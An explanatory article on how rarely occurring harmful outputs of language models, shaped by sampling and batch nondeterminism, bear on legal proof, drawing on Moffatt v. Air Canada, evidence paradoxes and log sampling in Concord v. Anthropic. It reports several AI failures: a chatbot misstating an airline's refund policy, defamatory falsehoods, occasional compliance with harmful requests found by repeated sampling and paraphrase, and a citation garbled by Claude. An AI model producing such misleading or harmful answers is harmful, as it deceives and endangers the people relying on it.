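# Rare Harmful Outputs of AI Models as Evidence in Court and Regulation

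## What does it mean that a model produces harmful output rarely?

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Large language models, the kind behind services such as ChatGPT, compose their answers partly by chance, so a model that handles a question safely in almost every conversation may still, once in a thousand or once in a million times, produce a false accusation, a page of a copyrighted novel or encouragement to self-harm. A court or regulator presented with such an output has to decide what it proves. It might show that the model is dangerous, that the company was careless, or only that a model used a very large number of times will eventually produce almost anything.

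### How chance enters, and what changes the odds

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities, a process called sampling. The model then calculates the next probabilities from the text so far, including the token just picked, so an unlikely word early on can change the rest of the answer. The same prompt (the text a user types in) can therefore produce different answers, none of which is the model's "real" answer.

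A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. In practice, outputs still vary at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test that gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

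Other users' traffic caused the variation. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers up. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change which word the model picks. When the engineers rewrote the software to remove that dependence, all 1,000 answers came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from the number and version of the chips, worst in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The answer "New York City" is harmless, but if a harmful output also appeared 8 times in 1,000 because of other users' traffic, re-entering the claimant's prompt would be an unreliable way to settle a dispute.

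A model's refusals can also vary when the same request is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the seed (the number that starts off the random draw). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Even at temperature 0, 5–12% did. Higher temperatures made the results less stable but not more harmful overall. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the text had become less coherent. These percentages probably don't carry over to the large commercial models. Another AI model also labelled the responses, and some of the apparent inconsistencies were labelling errors. Still, a tester who tries each request only once can't tell whether the model would refuse it consistently.

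The company running a service can also change how often harmful output appears. It can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and it can run filters that check requests or answers. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) lists precautions including a hidden rewrite of the user's prompt that replaces a character's name with a generic description, and a comparison of each output with the training data to block matches.

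The probability of a harmful output can also change when a model is updated. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely described Lemley, a law professor, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets, while version 4 did not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide rated 91% of an updated GPT-5's answers as compliant with the company's policy, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. A probability therefore applies only to one version under one set of settings, and a lawyer who tests the live service a year after the event may be testing a different system from the one involved.

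### Per-prompt probability, deployment rate and total count

People use "rare" for at least three quantities. The per-prompt probability is the chance that a given prompt, under fixed settings, produces the harmful output in a single sample. The deployment rate is the share of real users' conversations that contain the output. The total count is the number of times the output occurs across the service in a given period. A company can truthfully report a tiny figure for one of these quantities while another is large.

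The probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully is often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each gave a single answer per request at temperature 0, with both responding harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

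The probability that a model will answer a question harmfully can be stated only for a specific wording, because rephrasing the question can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

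The deployment rate folds in what people really type. Suppose, to keep it simple, that each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. If a share *w* of conversations uses a given prompt, and that prompt has probability *p* of a harmful answer, then it contributes *w* × *p* to the deployment rate, and the full rate is the sum over all prompts:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A prompt that nobody types adds nothing to the deployment rate R, even if it has a 50% chance of producing harmful output. Very different services can also have the same R. On one service, every conversation might carry a one-in-a-million risk. On another, one conversation in 100,000 might contain a prompt, say from a person in crisis, that produces harmful output one time in ten. Both have a deployment rate of one in a million, but the second has an identifiable group of users for whom the harm isn't rare.

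The total number of harmful outputs is the rate multiplied by the volume of use. At one harmful output per million conversations, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year. A billion is a round but plausible figure. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day (a conversation usually holds several), and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives the size of the audience a year later. At the average rate, a person who holds ten conversations a day has roughly a 0.4% chance of seeing the harmful output in a year. It is therefore accurate to say both that almost nobody will ever see the output and that it occurs a thousand times a day.

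When a model averages only one harmful output a day, some days have more than one and others have none. Angell and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote, with a million queries a day and a probability of at least one in a million, and conclude that the model would on average produce at least one harmful output each day. If the probability is exactly one in a million and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. At an average of 1,000 a day, the chance of a day with none is negligible.

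A reported rate can also change depending on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The definitions differ slightly, and both figures measure signs of distress in users, not harmful answers. The company also warned that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests "are not representative of average production traffic", so the 9% of answers that failed the self-harm test cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in deployment. Estimating that rate requires checking real conversations, and the margin of error depends on how many are checked.

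### What a claimant has to prove

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact, and in a civil case it usually falls on the claimant, the person who sues. Under the usual civil standard, the balance of probabilities, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and admissible if the rules let the court consider it. Its weight is how much it counts towards the decision once admitted. A rare output can be relevant and admissible but carry very little weight, depending on what the claimant wants to prove with it.

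Sometimes the output itself is the legal wrong, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied in time and got no refund, although an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

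Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Moffatt proved what the chatbot had said with a screenshot of one answer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to show how often the chatbot gave that answer, and the decision does not discuss it.

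Rarity might still matter in such a case. Rivers also found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". An airline with records of thousands of checks and a tiny error rate could have argued that it did take reasonable care. Air Canada offered no such records and did not explain what sort of chatbot it was, so the answer may not have been sampled. Rivers treated the chatbot like a static page, but a mistake on a static page reaches every visitor, while a sampled mistake might reach one in ten thousand. Nobody raised that difference before the tribunal. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, and the tribunal can accept evidence that a court would not admit.

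In defamation law, rarity matters because it affects what the company is likely to know about a false statement. Telling one other person is enough to publish a falsehood, so a single output to a single user could count as publication. But Henderson and colleagues think a company is in a worse position if it knows its software regularly generates a particular false statement and does nothing than if it knows only that its model sometimes gets things wrong. The company has quite possibly never heard of a falsehood that appears once in a million conversations.

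In other cases the claimant offers the output as evidence of a fact about the model, and how much it proves depends on the fact. One long word-for-word passage may be enough to show that a model has stored a copyrighted book, provided that nobody fed the passage in and the model did not fetch it from the web, because a model would not reproduce three pages of a novel by chance. Such a passage is an existence proof, meaning that it establishes that the model can produce the output but not how often it does. An existence proof is much weaker evidence of a defect. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to some requests when asked often enough, so a single bad answer hardly separates a careless developer from a careful one. If the claim is that a model has a disposition, such as a tendency to encourage delusions, then frequency is most of what the claimant has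 to prove.

The prompt also matters. Henderson and colleagues contrast "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?" with a request for a story about a robbery committed by a man with that name. A false report of robbery counts against the model if it answers the open question, but not if it is part of the story the user requested.

Finally, a claimant may need evidence of what happened in one particular conversation. Moffatt had a screenshot. Suppose another customer has none, the company has deleted its record of the conversation, and its engineers run the customer's prompt 100 times without getting the answer the customer describes. If each run has probability *p* of producing that answer, the chance that *n* runs all fail to produce it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples, 100 runs will all miss it about 90% of the time, so the test is very weak evidence against the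 customer. Bringing that figure down to 5% takes about 3,000 runs, all with the same model version, settings and preceding conversation that the customer had. Reproducing the answer would help the customer, but only by showing that the customer's account is possible.

Even with a perfect log, a claimant must still prove causation. Moffatt's same-day purchase and months of emails made the reliance easy to believe. Henderson and colleagues note that the link from words to injury can be much harder to establish in cases of suicide or self-harm.

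### Two questions the early surveys left open

Atkinson and Morrison reviewed the claims in 29 lawsuits against AI companies and listed unsettled questions about the most common ones. Two of these questions directly concern rarity. One is whether the frequency of infringing outputs matters or a single one is enough. The other is whether it matters how many times someone had to prompt the model before it produced one. They asked about copyright, where liability does not depend on the defendant's knowledge or intent, but both questions apply equally to defamatory or dangerous answers.

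For a fixed prompt, an output with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its probability and the number of attempts needed to produce it are easily confused. This relation no longer holds once the person prompting changes the wording between attempts. Repeating one prompt ten thousand times measures the probability that it produces the output. Someone who tries ten thousand different prompts is instead searching for wording that works, and the one that finally succeeds may produce the output often when repeated, even though the output almost never occurs in deployment. If a claimant exhibits only the successful output, without the number of attempts or the prompts that failed, the court cannot tell whether it came from repeating one prompt or from searching across many.

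## Can a statistic prove what happened in one case?

Suppose tests show that a chatbot, asked for the usual dose of a certain medicine, names a dangerous dose in 1 in 1,000 samples. A woman says it gave her the dangerous dose, and she took it and ended up in hospital. No record of the chat survives. The company accepts the 1 in 1,000 figure and argues that her story is therefore almost certainly untrue. Lawyers and philosophers have debated for more than fifty years what such a figure can prove about a single event. Their examples involve buses and rodeos, but most of the arguments also apply to the lost chat.

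### A bus, a rodeo and a prison yard

The best-known example grew out of a real accident that led to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about 1 a.m. on 6 February 1941, a woman was driving through Winthrop when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable listed a bus leaving at 12:45 a.m. on a thirty-minute trip that included the street. The trial judge still directed a verdict for the company, without letting the jury decide, and the higher court agreed. It reasoned that a private or chartered bus could have been on the road. At most, "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the driver's claim, and the court required evidence that would produce "actual belief"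 in the mind of whoever decides the case.

Nobody in that case put a number on the chances, but the law professor Laurence Tribe supplied one in 1971, in *Trial by Mathematics*. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses and Red Bus owns the rest. There are no other witnesses. If "more likely than not" just means a probability above 50%, Mrs Brown should win on the ownership figure alone, but most people feel that she shouldn't. Yet courts accept eyewitnesses who are no more reliable than that. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares a company that owns 70% of the buses with a witness who is right about 70% of the time. The risk of blaming the wrong company is 30% either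 way, but usually only the witness's testimony is enough for liability.

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed in, so a spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. If that is enough for the organisers to win the admission price from one spectator, it is enough to win it from all of them, including the 499 who already paid. A higher percentage doesn't seem to help much. In Charles Nesson's 1979 example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard while one stands aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one of them with no other evidence.

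The lost chat differs somewhat from these cases because the statistic favours the defendant and the claimant herself is a witness. A closer match to the blue bus would be a hypothetical case we can call the silent user. Suppose a model gives the dangerous dose in 60% of samples, and a user asks it for the dose, then dies of an overdose without telling anyone what it answered. The statistic then favours the user's family, and they have no other evidence of what the model answered.

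### One in 12 million, and one in 1,000

The standard warning about small probabilities in court is the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968). In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail run from the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description.

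At the trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, which is that the probability of several independent things all being true is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then proposed the probabilities himself: 1 in 10 for a man with a beard, 1 in 4 for a moustache, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a ponytail, 1 in 10 for a yellow car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product is 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted.

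The Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures, and the features weren't independent, since men with beards tend to have moustaches as well. But the judges also objected to what the prosecutor did with the result. Even a correct figure would have been only the chance that a random couple fits the description. It would not have been the chance that a couple who do fit it are innocent. An appendix to the opinion works this out. If *N* couples might have been in the area, and each has probability *p* of fitting the description, then, given that at least one couple fits, the chance that another does too is

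[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ − *Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹] / [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]

With *p* at 1 in 12 million and *N* close to 12 million, this comes to about 41%. So even if the prosecutor's number was right, there was a large chance that Los Angeles contained a second such couple.

In the lost-chat case, the company makes a related mistake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the defense attorney's fallacy. It takes the probability from before anyone has heard the evidence and presents it as the probability afterwards. The correct way to get from one to the other is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

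posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds that the model gave the woman the dangerous dose are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of her testimony. It is the probability that she would tell this story if it were true, divided by the probability that she would tell it if it were false. If the ratio is 1,000, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 999, or about even.

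If a million people ask the same question, about 1,000 will get the dangerous dose. If all of them come forward, and 1 in 1,000 of the others makes the same claim because they lie or misremember, there will be 1,000 true claims and 999 false ones. The likelihood ratio here is 1,000, because people who got the dose are 1,000 times as likely to make the claim as people who didn't. With a ratio of 100, only about 9% of the claims would be true, and with a ratio of 10,000, about 91% would be.

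Whether 1,000 is a reasonable ratio depends on how often people make a claim after getting the dangerous dose and how often they make one after getting a correct answer. False claims may well be rarer than 1 in 1,000, because hardly anyone who gets a correct answer goes on to sue. But many people who got the dangerous dose would never come forward either, perhaps because they noticed the mistake. If only one in ten of them made a claim, false claims would have to be as rare as 1 in 10,000 to keep the ratio at 1,000.

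The details of her story could matter more than her general honesty. Suppose the tests show that the model's rare wrong answer is always 50 mg, and she told the hospital "50 mg" before anyone had run the tests. If only one false story in ten would have included that figure, the ratio rises tenfold, and the probability that she is telling the truth rises from about 50% to 91%. The caution from *Collins* about independence applies here too. If the right dose is 5 mg, a person could misplace the decimal point as easily as a model could, and many of the false stories would then contain the same number. Enoch and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a newspaper that misprints a lottery result isn't equally likely to print every wrong number.

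The prior odds are also less certain than they look, since a different wording of her question might have had a very different probability, and the company's figure might come from the wrong group of conversations. A likelihood ratio for testimony is a guess, much like the prosecutor's 1 in 4 for moustaches. A court can use the calculation to work out how strong her evidence has to be, but not to measure how strong it is.

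Judges disagree about whether such sums belong in a courtroom. Tribe concluded that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics at trial, and that using it would conflict with other values even if it made verdicts more accurate. In England, the Court of Appeal criticised a judge's probabilistic reasoning in a 2018 family case. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) replied that the laws of probability keep fact-finding coherent, though they did not argue that judges must use Bayes' rule. Their position seems sensible for the lost chat. A judge can weigh the woman's account without numbers, but Bayes' rule shows that it would be an error to reject her account only because the event was rare.

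### What mock jurors did with 80%

Other people share the unease of judges and philosophers about bare statistics. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells asked people to decide a case in which a woman saw a bus kill her dog but couldn't tell whose bus it was. One group learned that Blue Bus ran 80% of the bus traffic on that road and Gray Bus ran the rest. Another group heard from an attendant whose records put a Blue Bus on the road at the time of the accident, and from a second witness who said such records were wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a Blue Bus killed the dog at 80% on average, but only 8.2% of the first group found Blue Bus liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

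So the participants had understood the statistic, but the probability they gave did not determine their verdict. In another comparison, an official testified that the tyre tracks matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Gray's. Participants tended not to hold Blue liable on this evidence, but tended to hold it liable when the official said he believed a Blue bus was responsible, based on a technique that is right 80% of the time. Wells proposed that people give weight to evidence only if its truth depends on what happened. The official's belief would be wrong if a Gray bus was responsible, while the traffic figures would be right in either case.

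Later experimenters proposed other explanations. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) found that participants were less willing to blame Blue when they could easily imagine that a Gray bus had done it, even though their estimate of the probability that a Blue bus had done it stayed the same. In one version, the witness admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a Gray bus. Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) found that participants who agreed that it is unfair to blame a company without proof of its direct involvement were more likely to decide in Blue's favor.

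If jurors treat AI cases in the same way, the form of an expert's evidence could matter more than its strength. An engineer might persuade few jurors by testifying that a model gives a certain answer in 80% of samples, but most of them by testifying that, after examining the user's phone with a method that is right 80% of the time, she believes the model gave that answer. Experiments about a dog's death are limited evidence of how jurors would decide AI cases, but the gap between 8.2% and 67.1% is very large for two pieces of evidence that the participants thought equally strong.

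### Should a witness count for more than a percentage?

Some defenders of probability in law think the jurors are simply wrong. They point out that eyewitnesses are less reliable than people suppose, and that courts would make fewer mistakes if they took good statistics seriously. Most scholars try to justify the distinction instead.

Thomson (1986) discusses a version with taxis, in which Red Cab's share of the cabs gives a probability of 0.6 that one of them caused the accident. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the argument, a court that finds against Red Cab on this basis can be right only by luck. Thomson would require a causal link between the evidence and the fact. If a witness correctly reports that the cab was red, its colour caused the report, but Red Cab's market share would have been the same whoever hit the victim. By this test, the woman's testimony about the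 lost chat is the right sort of evidence because, if it is true, the words on her screen caused it, while the company's figure of 1 in 1,000 has no such link to her conversation.

But a court can't check the causal link without already knowing what happened. If the woman is lying, nothing on her screen caused her testimony, yet the court may have acted properly in believing her. The test also fits Wells's results badly, because the mock jurors wouldn't rely on the tyre tracks even though the bus that killed the dog had left them. It's also unclear what a causal test implies for the silent user. Owning 80% of the buses doesn't make a bus hit anyone, but the model's probabilities did produce the answer, whatever it was.

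Enoch and colleagues use a looser requirement called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it if it were false. Someone who believes a lottery ticket has lost only because the odds were a million to one would believe the same about the winning ticket, but someone who has checked the numbers in a newspaper probably wouldn't. A finding against Blue Bus based only on its market share is insensitive, because the share would have been 80% even if a Red Bus had hit Mrs Brown. In the lost-chat case, a court that rejected the woman's claim only because of the low rate would have rejected it even if the model had given her the dangerous dose. A finding for the silent user's family based only on the 60% rate would also be insensitive.

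They then raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that a court may have no reason to care about sensitivity. They think that if you were choosing a criminal justice system for your children to live under, it would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge to prefer one that convicts only on sensitive evidence to one that convicts fewer innocent people. They answer that sensitivity matters because of incentives. If courts will convict someone just because 98% of the people in the stadium are gatecrashers, a person at the gate will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he might as well not buy one.

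The incentive argument works fairly well for the lost chat. If a low rate always defeated the claimant, the company would win every such case, including those in which the claim was true. It would have less reason to bring the rate down and some reason to delete its logs. The argument is more complicated for the silent user, because a developer can change its model's error rate, whereas a spectator can't change the percentage of gatecrashers. A rule that made the developer liable whenever the rate exceeded 50% would give it a good reason to get the rate below 50% but no reason to reduce it further. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that incentives work differently for companies deciding on precautions, and they leave open how the considerations balance in practice.

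The philosopher Martin Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that sensitivity is the wrong test for whether evidence can support a verdict. If a witness with a grudge would have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, but did see a Blue Bus, her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that knows nothing of the grudge can still properly accept it. In another case, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one has paid. Joe, who is carrying one, stole it on impulse and would otherwise have left with nothing. The evidence against him is therefore sensitive, but convicting him on the 99% figure would still be wrong. Enoch and colleagues could reply that they claim only that testimony is sensitive in the best cases. Even so, sensitivity is hard to apply in practice, because a judge usually has to decide what happened before saying whether the evidence was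 sensitive to it.

Smith instead proposes a test he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the claim were false than if it were true. If a witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one turns out to be red, no such explanation is needed. A court can judge normic support, unlike sensitivity, from the evidence in front of it.

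In the case of the lost chat, the woman's evidence has normic support because, if her story is false, something must explain why. Perhaps she took the figure from another website. The company's evidence lacks normic support because, if the model did give the dangerous dose, then a 1-in-1,000 output occurred, which needs no further explanation. But the woman's evidence would have normic support even if the likelihood ratio of her testimony were only 100 and her story only 9% likely to be true. Smith recognises that normic support can go with a low probability, and treats it as a necessary condition that can be combined with a probability threshold, so the woman would need to meet both.

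DNA evidence is the hardest case for Smith. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running a crime-scene sample through a database (a cold hit). An innocent person could match by chance, and that coincidence would need no further explanation, so the match lacks normic support. Yet some American appellate courts have upheld convictions based on little else. In one Missouri case, the judge relied on odds of one in a quintillion that the DNA had come from someone else. Smith doesn't claim that such convictions are illegitimate, and he accepts that one could treat them as a reason to reject his standard.

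Some people who think proof is a matter of probability have a simpler explanation for the bus case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kaye argues that when a claimant offers only a market share, the evidence is suspiciously thin, and this should itself lower the probability of the claim below 50%. Dale Nance argues that a claimant shouldn't win when evidence that one would reasonably expect is missing. Mrs Brown, for example, might reasonably be expected to ask Blue Bus for its drivers' schedules. The encyclopedia objects that the rodeo and prison yard cases are defined so that no further evidence is available, so nobody is to blame for its absence.

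That is a serious objection to missing evidence as a general solution to the paradoxes, but it is much weaker in real disputes about chatbots, because chats leave records on phones and servers that someone either kept or didn't. The gap counts against the woman if she deleted the conversation after hiring a lawyer, but it is hard to see why it should if the company erased it under a routine policy. This approach and the incentive argument seem the most useful to a court because both depend on facts it can find out, such as who held the record and who could have lowered the rate.

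### Where courts accept statistics about groups

Courts sometimes rely on statistics about groups. Enoch and Fisher describe the case law on statistical evidence as seemingly inconsistent, and two well-known American decisions show what can lead a court to accept or reject such evidence.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Supreme Court of California, 1980) concerned DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell alleged that her mother had taken DES while pregnant with her and that it had caused her cancer years later. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

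No one had to decide which company made the pills. Over many such cases, a company with 20% of the market pays for roughly 20% of the harm. In the blue bus case, by contrast, if an 80% share were enough for full liability, Blue Bus would pay for every accident with an unidentified bus and Red Bus would pay for none.

*Sindell* wouldn't help with the lost chat, though. Sindell didn't know who had made the harmful product. Here, everyone agrees whose chatbot the woman used, and the dispute is over whether it produced anything harmful. Market shares might help someone who could prove that a chatbot had supplied the dose but couldn't prove which company's chatbot it was.

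*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, a 2016 US Supreme Court decision, is closer because it involved missing records. Workers at an Iowa pork plant claimed overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time. An expert for the workers analysed 744 video observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in the cutting departments and 21.25 minutes in the slaughter department. The jury awarded about $2.9 million. Tyson objected that the averages hid differences between workers. The court upheld the award because each worker could have relied on the same study in an individual suit, and the study filled a gap left by Tyson's poor record-keeping.

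A company that fails to keep chat logs looks a little like an employer that fails to keep time sheets. The difference is that an average of 18 minutes is a fair approximation for most workers in a department, while an average of one dangerous dose per 1,000 users doesn't approximate what happened to any of them, because one user received the dose and the other 999 didn't.

The rate is much better evidence about the users as a group. If a million people independently asked the question under the tested conditions, about 1,000 would get the dangerous dose, with a 95% chance that the number would be between about 940 and 1,060. Although the rate wouldn't show which users received it, there would be no serious doubt that some did. That can matter when a claimant has to show only that an output reached somebody, as with the watermarked images in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

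### Logged outputs and failed repeats

Now suppose the chat, including the dangerous dose, turns up on the company's server. The company's expert suggests that the log must be corrupt because the model gives this answer only once in 1,000 samples. Whether this is plausible depends on how often the system records a dangerous dose that the model never gave. If that happens once in 10 million conversations, then 10 million conversations in which someone asks the question will produce about 10,000 genuine records of the dose and one false one. The model's low rate therefore gives almost no reason to doubt the log. But if the evidence is a screenshot that anyone could have edited, a court would have to weigh it much as it weighs testimony.

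The opposite mistake is to conclude that the output never occurred because repeated tests failed to reproduce it. If the model gives the wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers on average, the company's engineers could enter the woman's question 100 times and would usually get the right dose every time, even if she is telling the truth.

Bayes' rule shows that the test adds little. Suppose the court starts out considering two possibilities equally likely: the model gives the dangerous dose once in 1,000 samples, or it never does. After 100 matching runs without the dangerous dose, the probability of the 1-in-1,000 rate drops from 50% to 47.5%. After 3,000 such runs, it drops to about 5%, which gives the company a real argument.

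Even then, the repeats are evidence about the model and only indirectly about her conversation. Both sides accepted the rate of 1 in 1,000 at the start, so another 100 failures would add no evidence about what she saw. Each output is sampled independently, and the samples the engineers drew afterwards had no effect on hers.

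## What can a sample of real conversations show?

Measuring how often a model gives a harmful answer in everyday use requires checking what it told real users. A large service may hold hundreds of millions of recorded conversations, far more than anyone can read, so the two sides in a lawsuit may have to rely on a log sample, a set of conversations drawn from the company's archive. The share of sampled conversations that contain the harmful output is an estimate of the deployment rate.

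Suppose 60 out of 1 million sampled conversations contain a particular harmful output. The estimate is 60 per million, but a second sample of the same size might have contained 52 or 71. For rare outputs, the count typically varies by about its own square root, which is roughly 8 here. Statisticians usually report a range that extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, in this case 45 to 75 per million. They call it a 95% confidence interval because ranges calculated this way include the true rate for about 95% of samples. The relative margin of error is the distance from the estimate to either end of the range, as a percentage of the estimate. Here it is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

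### How many conversations are enough?

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing the AI company Anthropic in California over its use of their song lyrics. The publishers wanted to see users' prompts to Anthropic's model, Claude, and its outputs. The archive held hundreds of millions of records, each a prompt with its output, from a six-month period starting in September 2023. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of these records and barred it from arguing later that the sample did not represent the archive.

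Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal*, points out that statistical significance is normally a property of a test result, not of a sample. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, took the judge to want a sample large enough to estimate how often users ask Claude for lyrics. For a very large archive, the standard formula is

n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

where *n* is the number of records needed, *p* is the expected prevalence (the share of records that contain the event), *E* is the relative margin of error and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

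Both sides used 95% confidence, and the publishers accepted Anthropic's assumed prevalence of 0.006%, or 60 in a million, for the sake of the calculation. They disagreed about the margin of error. With a margin of 25%, the formula gives 1,024,365 records, and Anthropic offered 1 million. The publishers wanted a margin of 5% and asked for 24.5 million. The formula gives 25.6 million for that margin, and the lower figure may reflect a correction for sampling a noticeable part of the archive.

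In May 2025, the court in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) ordered a sample of 5 million records. The legal research service Midpage (2025) gives the margin of error as about 11.3%, which matches the formula's result. Anthropic had apparently offered 5 million as a fallback, according to a letter OpenAI (2025) filed in its own copyright case.

| | Records | Lyric requests expected at 0.006% | Relative margin | 95% range for the prevalence |
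|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer | 1 million | 60 | 25% | 0.0045–0.0075% |
| Court's order | 5 million | 300 | 11.3% | 0.0053–0.0067% |
| Publishers' request | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% | 0.0057–0.0063% |

For rare events, the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many examples the sample contains. A 25% margin takes about 61 examples and a 5% margin about 1,540, so making the margin five times narrower takes about 25 times as many records. Chen argued that the extra precision wasn't worth the effort of producing and analysing the records, and that statisticians consider unnecessarily large samples an unethical waste of resources. That principle makes most sense in medical trials, where every extra participant bears some risk. With chat logs, the nearest equivalent is the loss of privacy for users whose conversations the lawyers would read.

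In the *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers replied that researchers commonly use a 5% margin even for rare events and that 25% is at the outer limit of standard practice. One article that Chen cited for the 25% margin was listed with the wrong title and authors because a lawyer had used Claude to format the citation, as Dukanovic explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). The article, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, suggests relative margins between 10% and 50% for rare events because narrower margins require impractically large samples in many studies. The court's 11.3% margin is within that range, but the publishers' 5% is below it.

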